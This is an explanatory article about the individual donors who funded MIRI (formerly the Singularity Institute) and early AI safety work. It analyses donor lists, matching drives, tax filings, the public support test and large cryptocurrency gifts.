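# Individual donors to MIRI and early AI safety groups

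## Who were the individual donors, and what do the public records show?

Before large foundations took an interest, individual donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They included programmers, company founders, professional poker players and cryptocurrency holders. The best-documented recipient is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, which publishes the names and lifetime totals of its larger donors with their permission.

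MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It began accepting donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and took its present name in January 2013. From 2013, its mission was to make the arrival of smarter-than-human machines go well, mainly through mathematical research.

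The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024, worked on some of the same questions as MIRI. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a research advisor to MIRI. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) includes a summary of the year's work by Stuart Armstrong, who was an FHI researcher and a MIRI research associate at the same time. As an independent US charity, MIRI must file a Form 990, a yearly financial return that the public can read. FHI was part of a British university and had no such return of its own.

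"Individual donor" here means a person or couple giving their own money directly, whether by name or anonymously. An institutional funder is a foundation or fund with staff or a formal process for choosing grants. Some money is hard to classify. The Thiel Foundation is legally an institution, but its money comes from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants that Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, largely funds. In December 2020 MIRI put SFF's support for the year at $903,000. The entries in Timelines for the same two grant rounds attribute $823,000 to Tallinn personally and $40,000 to Jed McCaleb, so nearly all of SFF's support came from two people.

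### How to read MIRI's lists

The main source is MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a web page whose lists MIRI last updated on April 30, 2026. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its whole history but names only those who have given at least $5,000 in total and wish to be recognised. There are 184 named entries, twelve of them companies, foundations or funds. The other 96 percent of contributors either gave less or preferred not to appear.

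Each entry is a single lifetime total without dates, so a reader cannot tell someone who gave $1,000 a year for twenty years from someone who gave $20,000 once. MIRI also does not adjust for inflation, so $5,000 given in 2001 counts the same as $5,000 given in 2025.

The figures also include what MIRI calls "matching funds leveraged". In a matching drive, one or more donors promise to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. Someone who gave $10,000 during a one-for-one drive may therefore be listed at $20,000. MIRI does not say whether it also credits the second $10,000 to the matching donor. If it does, the entries add up to more than MIRI received.

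The size of this effect probably varies a lot from donor to donor. In its review of 2017, MIRI attributed $295,899 in bitcoin to the professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, who ran a matching challenge with the group Raising for Effective Giving. None of the three is on the list. They may have declined to be listed, or MIRI may have credited their money to the people whose gifts they matched. Christian Calderon's entry, by contrast, seems to contain no matching money, because its total of $367,574 is within a dollar of the single bitcoin gift that MIRI reported from Calderon in 2017.

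A second page, MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, lists contributors of at least $500,000, including some who do not want their names published. It briefly describes each contributor but gives no amounts. Three of the anonymous donors are investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. One of these three, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is listed first, above the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which gave $15.9 million according to the Top Contributors page. The donors whose totals are public appear in descending order of amount, so this anonymous person has probably given more than any named donor. The list is incomplete, since SFF and the biologist Blake Borgeson have each given more than $500,000 and neither is on it.

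MIRI's annual Form 990 covers its finances, but the public copy does not name donors. Using these filings, the news organisation ProPublica reports in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* that MIRI had $1.53 million in revenue and $6.51 million in expenses in 2024. Even combined, the three records are not enough to reconstruct who paid for what in a given year.

### The distribution of gifts by size

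About 170 people and couples on the April 2026 list have lifetime totals below $1 million, and together they gave roughly $9.05 million. Five people with totals between $500,000 and $1 million gave $3.25 million of this, twelve with totals between $100,000 and $500,000 gave $1.99 million, and some 153 entries between $5,000 and $100,000 account for the other $3.81 million. The table divides that last group further.

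| Lifetime total | Entries | Sum | Share of the $9.05M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $1 million | 5 | $3.25M | 36% |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 12 | $1.99M | 22% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 22 | $1.49M | 16% |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 92 | $2.05M | 23% |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 39 | $0.26M | 3% |

These counts are approximate because couples who give jointly count as one entry and two family foundations are left out, though a household presumably funds each. The list also has both a Kevin Fischer and a Kevin R. Fischer, who may be the same person.

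Seventeen people supplied 58 percent of the money. The median entry is a little under $20,000, and the 39 smallest entries together come to less than Calderon's one gift of bitcoin. But the 114 entries between $10,000 and $100,000 total about $3.5 million, slightly more than the top five combined.

Open Philanthropy has given $15.9 million. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation have each given about $1.6 million. Together, the 170 smaller donors have given a little over half as much as Open Philanthropy, and slightly more than Buterin, Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation combined.

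The value of $9.05 million to MIRI depends heavily on when it arrived. It would last less than seventeen months at MIRI's 2024 rate of spending, but more than four years at the 2017 rate of just under $2.1 million a year. The missing dates matter most here, because a modest gift to a small organisation can make more difference than a large one to the same organisation a decade later.

Some of these donors also worked for MIRI. Nate Soares, its executive director from 2015 to 2023, is listed at $33,230, and Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher who left in 2017, at $117,199. Sam Eisenstat and Jesse Liptrap, whom MIRI hired as research staff in 2017, are listed at $12,356 and $29,702. These are lifetime totals, so they don't show whether the four gave before, during or after their employment.

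### The five largest named donors below $1 million

Jed McCaleb ($773,137) developed Ripple and Stellar, two systems for exchanging currencies, and earlier founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. Well over half of his total came in one gift of XRP, Ripple's currency, which Timelines values at $500,000. Loren Merritt ($750,000) developed x264, a software library that compresses video. MIRI doesn't list either of them as holding a position in the organisation.

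MIRI describes Richard Schwall ($573,730) as founder and "Chief Financier" of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, which suggests an organised effort to fund work on threats to humanity and not just personal gifts to one charity. MIRI nonetheless lists the money under Schwall's own name, and it mentions no role for Schwall at MIRI. An older copy of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has no entry for Schwall, which would make sense if Schwall's donations passed $500,000 only recently.

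Edwin Evans ($639,196), cofounder of Linc Global, has been both a donor and an officer. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Tallinn together matched gifts to SIAI. He later chaired MIRI's board until 2023, when MIRI announced in October that Yudkowsky was now chair and that Evans would remain a member. Evans was still a director in 2026, according to his page on MIRI's website.

MIRI explained the change as a way to make titles reflect the weight Yudkowsky's views already carried in its strategy. The board also gave Yudkowsky, Soares and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, a research budget each, because the three disagreed about which technical work was most promising. On MIRI's own account, then, the organisation's direction came largely from its senior staff. Evans's years as chair show that a major donor could hold formal responsibility for the organisation's affairs, but they do not show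 that money bought control over the research.

Of the five, Blake Borgeson ($510,492) has had the most visible part in MIRI's work. Borgeson trained as an electrical engineer and in 2005 co-founded BuildASign.com, an online business with more than $80 million in revenue in 2015, according to Recursion's *Board of Directors*. Borgeson later earned a doctorate in bioinformatics at the University of Texas at Austin, then co-founded Recursion Pharmaceuticals and led its machine-learning work as chief technology officer.

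Borgeson helped MIRI with recruitment when it was trying to hire engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI acknowledged this help as substantial in its review of 2017, which it published late in 2018 and which already describes Borgeson as a board member. The financial data site Zonebourse, on its page *Blake Borgeson*, dates the board seat to September 1, 2018. That date is consistent with MIRI's review, although a data aggregator is weaker evidence than a document from MIRI.

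Borgeson also led the decision on whether to move MIRI's office. MIRI had been considering leaving the Bay Area since 2020, when much of its staff lived and worked in more rural places during the COVID-19 pandemic and liked it. According to Timelines, MIRI had decided by July 1, 2021 to stay for the time being because it was too unsure of its long-term strategy. MIRI's *Blake Borgeson* confirms that Borgeson was still a director in 2026.

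Two of the five have sat on the board, and one of them took on a substantial part of the organisation's practical work.

### Who has gone on giving

An earlier version of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, with lists dated November 13, 2021, shows whose totals have since changed. MIRI updates its count of contributors separately from the lists, and the count rose from 4,473 to 4,596 while the 2021 lists stayed in place. A copy saved years later can therefore look newer than the totals it lists.

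| Donor | November 2021 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 | none |
| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | $750,000 | none |
| Edwin Evans | $564,197 | $639,196 | +$74,999 |
| Richard Schwall | $473,730 | $573,730 | +$100,000 |
| Blake Borgeson | $350,492 | $510,492 | +$160,000 |

Both board members and Schwall kept giving. The three increases total about $335,000, but part of that may be matching money. For example, if all of Borgeson's $160,000 came through one-for-one matching drives, Borgeson's own contribution would have been $80,000.

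McCaleb's and Merritt's totals did not change in those four and a half years, which is reasonable evidence that neither gave directly to MIRI under their own name. It is weaker evidence that they stopped supporting MIRI, because McCaleb had already given to it through SFF's grant process in 2020, and MIRI now lists SFF separately.

MIRI lists both men under "Recent", its heading for people with at least $500 of support in the past five years. They may have given between May and November 2021, or MIRI may have applied the rule loosely. There is some sign of loose application in Liptrap's listing, which was under "Past" in 2021, when that meant less than $500 since 2015, and is now under "Recent" although Liptrap's total has risen by only $52.

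Seventeen people and couples listed under "Recent" in 2026 were not on the 2021 lists. The largest of these entries is $43,205. Some of them must be new or growing donors, though others may have given long ago and only later agreed to be named. Three entries from 2021, totaling less than $20,000, have disappeared. Two totals have fallen, Paul Crowley's by $8,447 and Robin Powell's by $2,855. MIRI gives no reason, but it most likely corrected its records or changed how it credits matching money. Small changes on these lists are therefore poor evidence about any one person, but bookkeeping is unlikely to explain Borgeson's and Schwall's six-figure rises.

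## How was the Singularity Institute paid for from 2000 to 2013, and why did small gifts matter?

Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded SIAI with Yudkowsky, were its first funders. Timelines quotes an early page of the institute's website that describes SIAI as "funded solely by individual donors". From April 2001, donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income, as Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, and could pay by check, credit card or PayPal.

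The sums were small at first. SIAI ended 2004 with a little over $32,000, according to Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a study of the institute's tax returns. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and it stated in its returns that no public funds went into the grants because he was also an officer. The money probably came from insiders such as the Atkinses, although Reinhart doesn't identify the source.

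Peter Thiel increased the scale of SIAI's funding. Between December 20, 2005 and February 19, 2006, he matched other people's gifts to SIAI up to $100,000, and according to Timelines, donors gave enough to claim all of it. His $100,000 alone was three times what SIAI had held at the end of 2004. He joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the matching drive closed.

A larger appeal followed in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) describes it as a $400,000 matching challenge with Thiel's backing, and Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts Thiel's share at half the matching funds. That would be $200,000, but Reinhart found only $125,000 from Thiel for 2007. Thiel may have paid the rest in another year, or other donors may not have given enough for him to owe the full amount.

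### Reinhart's study of the tax returns

Reinhart had no connection with SIAI and had never given to it, but was considering a donation. He downloaded its returns for 2002 to 2009 and entered the figures in a spreadsheet. He had wrongly expected to find an organisation that lost money and lived on many small donations from futurists and readers of LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

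SIAI had run a surplus in every year except 2008, when it seems to have spent money left over from 2007. But most of its income came from Thiel and a few other large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart rejected his earlier guess and judged that these three gifts, which totaled $323,000, made up most of the institute's public support that year.

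Reinhart said he favoured donating by the end of his study, but this is little reason to doubt his finding about large donors, which contradicted his expectations and which he considered a weakness. The returns contain some mistakes. For example, the opening balance for 2006 is $70,179 too low. Reinhart thought SIAI had probably recorded some of its 2005 expenses incompletely, and he found no reason in the later returns to think that money was missing.

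He was more concerned about reserves. At its current rate of spending, SIAI had less than a year's expenses in the bank, so losing a major donor would have forced it to cut its work. He recommended that it build up a year's reserves and find more donors.

SIAI's finances were much the same in early 2011. Its staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Based on these rough figures, given in conversation, Thiel provided between 36 and 50 percent of SIAI's income. Even at the higher income estimate, SIAI could not have covered its costs without him.

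The institute had one other substantial source of income, the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it started in 2006 and began charging for in 2008. In 2009 SIAI received $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from the conference. But the Summit cost a lot to run, and staff described it to Karnofsky as only slightly profitable, so gifts had to pay for nearly everything else.

Very small gifts brought in little money. Louie Helm, who helped coordinate SIAI's fundraising, wrote under Reinhart's study that the institute's page on Causes, a Facebook donation service, had raised $9,606.01. That was less than four percent of what Thiel had given in a year. SIAI also took small donations in other ways, so this isn't the full amount, but it gives some idea of the difference in scale.

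The institute's outreach did bring in people who could give more. Staff told Karnofsky that a programme of residential fellowships had almost paid for itself through donations. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction he began publishing online in 2010, also attracted donors. When MIRI later asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, four named the story. Donors at this level gave less than Thiel but more than the many small givers Reinhart had imagined.

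### The theft of 2009 and the new board

SIAI reported in its 2009 return that $118,803 had been stolen, which was more than Thiel's first match and equal to 27 percent of the gifts SIAI received that year. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the theft in November, and SIAI hired her the next month as chief compliance officer. According to a July 2012 statement quoted in Timelines, two former employees had taken the money. By then SIAI had won judgments against them for full repayment, but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

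Some readers of Reinhart's study found the theft embarrassing for an organisation that asked people to trust its judgment about much larger risks. One commenter replied that board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed transactions at monthly meetings. The commenter added that most of the board had been replaced, and that it now consisted of three recent major donors, along with Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

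Donors held three of the five seats on the new board. They had an obvious interest in preventing another theft from SIAI, and the commenter presented the new board as part of the remedy. But the change also gave people who supplied much of the money a majority on the board that oversaw it. The comment doesn't name the three donors or mention any dispute in which they outvoted the staff.

### How a matching drive worked

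SIAI got large and small donors to give together mainly through matching drives. In the Tallinn–Evans challenge, for example, which ran from December 21, 2010 to January 20, 2011, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans promised to match every dollar that others gave, up to $125,000 (MIRI, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*).

If other donors had given $80,000, Tallinn and Evans would have owed $80,000, and SIAI would have received $160,000. If others had given $150,000, the two would have owed $125,000, their cap, and SIAI would have received $275,000. In general, when other donors give *G* and the cap is *C*, the charity receives *G* plus the smaller of *G* and *C*.

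Other donors gave the full $125,000, so the drive raised $250,000, about half of what SIAI then spent in a year. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* says that the institute depended "entirely on contributions from individual donors". That leaves out the conference income but fairly describes how SIAI paid for its research.

At a December 2010 event for eight unconventional non-profits, including SIAI, Thiel's foundation offered to match up to $1,000 from each guest to each organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimates that about 200 people attended, which would have capped the match at $1.6 million in total and $200,000 for SIAI. SIAI could therefore get a large match only if many guests gave, whereas under the Tallinn–Evans rules one rich person could have claimed the whole match.

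In the summer 2011 drive, many donors shared the cost of the match. The cap was the same $125,000, but MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists nineteen backers, an average of about $6,600 each. They included Zahra and Cartmell, along with Evans and Schwall, whose later totals put them among MIRI's largest donors. The list also includes Luke Nosek, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal; the company Quixey; Helm, who worked for SIAI; and a backer using the name Clippy. Another backer put their own share at $1,100, so a matching donor did not need to give a large sum.

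Some of the people who responded gave more than that, so wealth didn't cleanly separate the donors who matched gifts from the people who gave them. Gifts announced on LessWrong during the drive ranged from $500 to $10,000. One person gave $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account, and another had Google match a gift of just over $1,000.

SIAI could not count on reaching its fundraising goals. On the last day of a $100,000 drive in February 2010, it was still $11,840 short, as Khan (2010) noted in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. In late December 2011, an appeal on LessWrong was titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. A year later, SIAI extended the deadline of a $115,000 drive from January 5 to January 20, according to *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012).

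In the winter of 2013, after SIAI had become MIRI, Thiel offered three dollars for each dollar from new large donors, so a first gift of $10,000 would bring MIRI $40,000. The higher rate was an incentive for people who had not yet given much, and MIRI needed these donors most if it was to rely less on its existing supporters.

### Would the matching donors have given anyway?

In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong questioned the premise of the summer drive. SIAI was asking people to believe that about twenty of its regular donors would give some of their money only if others gave the same amount. The commenter argued that, unless these donors had agreed to spend the money on something else, they would probably give it to SIAI when the drive ended.

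This matters because SIAI told donors that they could "double" their impact. If the probability that the matching donor would have given the money anyway is *p*, a one-dollar gift brings the charity, on average, 1 + (1 − *p*) dollars that it would not otherwise have had. The gift fully doubles only if *p* is zero, and the match adds nothing if *p* is one. With Thiel's three-for-one offer the formula becomes 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so if Thiel was 90 percent likely to give the money regardless, each new dollar was worth $1.30 to MIRI, not $4.

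The backer with $1,100 replied with a plan. If the drive reached its goal, SIAI would get the full $1,100, and Microsoft would match it. If the drive reached only 80 percent, SIAI would get 80 percent of the money, and the backer would spend the rest on a party that they would not otherwise have held. Each dollar from another donor would then bring in one from the backer and one from Microsoft, for a total of three. The backer added that the total had been at least 2.9 even under an earlier plan, made before the objection, which implies that they had seen only about a 5 percent chance of SIAI getting the money regardless.

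That answer is direct, but it covers less than one percent of the $125,000, and the backer called the plan non-binding. It tells us little about Zahra, Cartmell or Evans, who had all supported SIAI before. The extended deadline in the winter of 2012–13 slightly supports the objection, since a charity that gives people more time to claim a match is trying to make sure the matching donors pay in full. A donor who wanted to hold SIAI strictly to the terms would have had reason to refuse the extension.

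A match can still be useful when it adds no money of its own, because it gives people a deadline and a visible goal, and may persuade them to give when they would otherwise have put it off. One LessWrong user objected to this too, calling the appeal's urgency artificial, but then donated. Another replied that these were ordinary fundraising techniques. The Singularity Institute received $125,000 from other donors during the Tallinn–Evans challenge, whether or not Tallinn and Evans would have given their own money without it.

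### The public support test

Another reply to the objection gave a reason for small gifts that didn't depend on the matching donors' intentions. It quoted an explanation of US tax law by someone who evidently spoke for SIAI, since they wrote of "our major supporters". Under the public support test, a charity like SIAI must get a minimum share of its income from the public and not from a few large donors. The writer warned that SIAI was "running short on public support" and so needed small donations more than their size suggested.

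In simplified form, the tax authority counts each donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. It adds up the amounts that count and divides by the total:

public share = sum of min(each donor's gifts, 2% of total support) ÷ total support

The explanation quoted on LessWrong gives the period as four years, but the authority now measures public support over five. A charity passes if its public share is at least one third. It can also pass with as little as 10 percent if other evidence shows that it serves the public and seeks its support. In judging this, the authority considers whether the board represents the public or a limited number of donors, so having major donors in three of the five board seats would not have helped SIAI's case.

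A hypothetical charity has one donor who gives $1.1 million over the period and four who give $100,000 each. The rest of its money comes from small donors, whose gifts are all below the 2 percent limit. The table compares two possible amounts from these small donors.

| | Small donors give $500,000 | Small donors give $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total support | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Limit for each donor (2%) | $40,000 | $36,000 |
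| Amount that counts from the five large donors | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Amount that counts from small donors | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Public share | 35% | 26.7% |

The charity passes in the first case but falls below one third in the second, although its large donors gave the same amount in both. With only $300,000 in small gifts, it would have to take about $514,000 less from the five large donors to get back to one third. As long as all five remain above the limit, each extra dollar from small donors lets the charity accept about $3.30 more from large ones and still pass. A charity that keeps failing the test can lose its public charity status and become a private foundation, which is subject to stricter rules.

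Having many donors helps a charity pass the test, even if they are all wealthy. Each donor above the limit adds two percentage points to the public share, so seventeen of them would be enough to pass without any small gifts. But SIAI had only a few donors at Thiel's level. If it had received gifts at its 2009 rate for five years, its total would have been about $2.2 million and the limit for each donor about $43,000. Most of the $250,000 that Thiel gave in one year would not have counted toward the public share.

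For the same reason, the summer drive of 2011 suited SIAI better than the Tallinn–Evans challenge. The challenge had only two matching donors, so much of their money could fall above the limit. Because the summer drive had nineteen, most of the matching money could count, except where a backer had already given a great deal, as Zahra had in 2007.

A small gift has this extra value only when a charity is close to the test's threshold and has large donors ready to give more. The writer quoted on LessWrong said SIAI was close to the threshold, but didn't give its public share. Whether it had large donors ready to give more is less certain. In February 2011 SIAI's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they also said a full research team could one day cost several million dollars a year.

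## How did cryptocurrency and a few very large gifts change MIRI's fundraising?

In early 2011 Peter Thiel was SIAI's largest source of income. Between 2014 and 2021, holders of cryptocurrency four times broke MIRI's record for the largest gift from an individual. MIRI's income therefore came to depend partly on cryptocurrency prices, which can multiply or collapse within a year.

### The large gifts of 2014 to 2021

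The first of these gifts was Jed McCaleb's donation of XRP, worth about $500,000 at the time, when one XRP traded at around two cents. In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, decided to accept XRP as well as bitcoin and asked McCaleb for advice. According to Muehlhauser's account in CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, McCaleb replied that he had already been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP.

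MIRI (2014) found the gift hard to value and thought it held too much XRP for a balanced portfolio. It exchanged some for dollars and bitcoin, offered some for sale to its supporters, and kept a large part as an investment. The $500,000 figure is therefore the value on the day of the gift, and MIRI may have ended up with more or less to spend. The date is also uncertain, because Timelines puts the gift around January 2014 but MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) counts it as 33 percent of contributions for 2013.

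MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) announced that an anonymous investor had given $1.01 million in ETH, Ethereum's currency, on May 30, 2017. The gift was a surprise and equaled more than half of MIRI's 2016 budget of roughly $1.75 million. Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in ETH that December. In 2018 a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada, gave $1.02 million through a fund that offered Canadian donors tax advantages.

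The gifts of 2021 were far larger. An anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a coin designed to keep a stable price. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). On May 12, Buterin unexpectedly gave 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159. That gift and his December 2017 gift make up 95 percent of his lifetime total.

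The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the MKR money in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compared this to a multi-year grant. The yearly limit was about two-thirds of what MIRI had spent in 2018, so one sale of tokens gave it a substantial, predictable income for four years.

MIRI has given two accounts of this donor's earlier giving. In May 2021, it announced that the MKR donor had also given the $1.01 million in 2017. Its current list of the largest contributors instead has one anonymous investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and "a different" one who gave in 2017. In 2018, MIRI clearly thought these were two people, because it called the Canadian donor "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" (MIRI 2018). The current list is probably right, since it is more recent and explicitly separates the two donors,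 whose gifts were similar enough in size to be easily confused. Either way, the MKR donor has given at least $16.6 million.

### Who paid for the 2017 fundraiser?

MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser brought in $2,504,625, twice its highest target. MIRI published enough detail to show where most of the money came from.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | 31% |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | 15% |
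| Match by Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | $300,000 | 12% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | 4% |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | 2% |
| 42 donors who gave $5,000 to $50,000 | $631,595 | 25% |
| 75 donors who gave $500 to $5,000 | $113,556 | 5% |
| Everything else | $168,678 | 7% |

The first five sources gave $1.59 million, or 64 percent of the total. All were individuals except the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a grantmaking charity. The match is harder to classify, because the three poker players who offered it to MIRI and nine other organisations paid only as other people gave. Donors reached MIRI's $300,000 cap within two weeks. Without the match, the remaining four sources gave 52 percent of the total.

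The last row of the table can't consist only of small gifts. About 236 donors are not in any of the other rows. Even if each had given just under $500, their gifts would total at most $118,000, so at least $50,000 in the last row must have come from somewhere else. Some of it was probably matching money from employers, which MIRI mentions but does not list separately.

About $1.65 million, two-thirds of the money, came as cryptocurrency. Buterin, the poker players, Calderon and van Voorden gave $1.49 million of that. MIRI described Calderon and van Voorden as bitcoin investors. Everyone else gave only about $160,000 in cryptocurrency, so MIRI benefited from the boom mainly through a few people who had profited from it.

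Apart from the five largest sources, the fundraiser raised $913,829. That would have passed MIRI's $850,000 target, but not its top target of $1.25 million. MIRI had considered $850,000 enough to roughly double its research staff over two years. The other donors could therefore have paid for MIRI's main plan by themselves, if they had given as much without the poker players' match.

In 2017, MIRI received $5,849,500, about 42 percent of it in cryptocurrency. The remaining $3.4 million was still one and a half times the 2016 total. Much of that increase came from Open Philanthropy, whose payment rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Excluding cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy, MIRI's income rose from roughly $1.8 million to $2.1 million.

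### How the money changed MIRI's plans

A year earlier, MIRI had been short of money for hiring. Its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) said that MIRI could not afford three-month trials for some potential researchers it wanted to try out. An extra $75,000 a year would probably have paid for one more trial over the next eighteen months. MIRI mainly wanted its fundraisers to provide a stable source of money for salaries. Individual donors did not have to give every year, as long as donors as a group gave about the same amount each year. If total giving was going to vary a lot, MIRI would need larger reserves before hiring many people.

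After the 2017 fundraiser, MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million, according to its *2018 in review* (2019). About $170,000 went to nine research interns and $300,000 to securing and renovating a new office. MIRI also ran eight workshops for computer scientists and raised the pay of some staff who had been earning well below market rates.

MIRI could cut back on workshops and internships if donations fell, but salaries were a lasting commitment. In November 2018 it expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, more than twice its 2017 spending, and aimed to raise enough each year to pay for the next (MIRI, 2018). The yearly limits on the MKR gift suited MIRI better than an unrestricted windfall would have, because they spread the money over several years of salaries.

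### Five fundraisers compared

| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,403 |
| 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | $2,348 |
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $6,996 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | $2,735 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | over 259 | up to $2,321 |

MIRI's 2017 fundraiser raised 4.3 times as much as the one in 2016, from only 1.4 times as many donors. The next year, MIRI had ten fewer donors and raised $1.55 million less. Much of the 2017 increase came from a few people. Without the five largest sources, the 2017 average per donor falls to about $2,600, close to the averages for the other years, although those still include their own largest gifts.

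Unlike the other drives, the summer 2015 drive had no match and was followed by a second fundraiser that winter. Soares (2015) explained that the large donors who would usually have offered a match gave directly. The two fundraisers together raised about $960,000, slightly more than the 2018 fundraiser, so 2015 was a better year than it might appear from the table.

In 2016 MIRI missed its $750,000 target by about $160,000. MIRI guessed that many donors were waiting until the end of the year, and this seems to have been right, because further gifts had closed the gap by December 22.

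Fundraiser totals also make the fall in MIRI's income after 2017 look larger than it was. The 2018 fundraiser raised 62 percent less than the one before it, but MIRI received just over $5.1 million in all of 2018, only 12 percent less than in 2017. The Canadian investor's $1.02 million and most of the year's $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy had arrived before the fundraiser began.

### Why did the 2019 fundraiser fall short?

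MIRI hoped to raise $1 million in its 2019 fundraiser and raised $601,120. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall and says that MIRI did not know how much each had contributed. The published figures are enough to test some of them.

One was the price of cryptocurrency, especially ETH, which was much lower than in 2017. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price before giving again. This helps explain why 2019 fell so far below 2017, but not why it fell below 2018. Holders of cryptocurrency gave only about 6 percent of the money in the 2018 fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. That is roughly $57,000, and the total fell by $351,000 the following year. Prices may still have contributed to the missed target if MIRI had counted on a recovery. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*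 (2026) similarly notes that cryptocurrency holders had historically given substantial amounts in boom years.

The loss of matching money explains the fall from 2018 much better. Matches supplied about 37 percent of the 2018 total, or $352,000. The largest came from the Double Up Drive, in which Dan Smith and other poker players matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI. That match alone equals 65 percent of the fall in 2019. MIRI took part in one outside matching campaign that year, down from three in 2018.

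These matches also more plausibly brought in extra money than the ones SIAI's regular donors had offered. The remaining campaign in 2019 was Facebook's, which had $7 million in matching funds for charities in general and ran out within 14 seconds. MIRI's supporters gave $45,915 in time to have it matched, and if they had been slower, the matching funds would have gone to other charities. Such matches were unpredictable, however. In 2018, for example, Tom Crowley added $1.127 million to the Double Up Drive's overall pool after winning a tournament during the campaign.

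In 2018, the cryptocurrency company WeTrust ran a smaller match that rewarded charities for having many donors. It used a method that Buterin had developed with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. The basic version adds up the square roots of a charity's gifts and squares the total to find how much the charity should receive. A hundred gifts of $1 produce (100 × √1)² = $10,000, while one gift of $100 produces (√100)² = $100 and earns no match. WeTrust had a limited pool and may have used a different version. MIRI won over 91 percent of the pool with 64 gifts, but the whole campaign brought it only a little over $31,000.

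MIRI also thought it might have been unlucky. One to four large donors strongly affected each fundraiser, and many of them gave only once or irregularly. Suppose four people each have an even chance of giving $200,000 each year. Together they give an average of $400,000 a year, but they give nothing in one year out of sixteen, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, is $200,000. If 400 people each have an even chance of giving $2,000, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only $20,000.

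The figures fit this explanation. Buterin and Calderon each gave more than $100,000 in 2017, and nobody did in 2019. But the example assumes that donors decide independently, and holders of ETH may not, because they all see the same price. If several of them wait for the price to rise before giving, the effect of a bad market can look like bad luck with individual donors.

Some supporters had also stopped earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and gone to work directly on the problems they cared about. MIRI linked this to changing advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In 2018, the number of returning donors grew, while the number of new donors fell by 27 percent. This is some evidence against a large effect before 2019, since the number of returning donors should have fallen if many people had made the switch by then. But a few generous donors could have left without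 changing the count much.

MIRI had encouraged supporters to give sooner, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019. Others may have thought that MIRI needed their money less because it had grown. Both explanations are consistent with the totals, but testing them would require the giving histories of individual donors.

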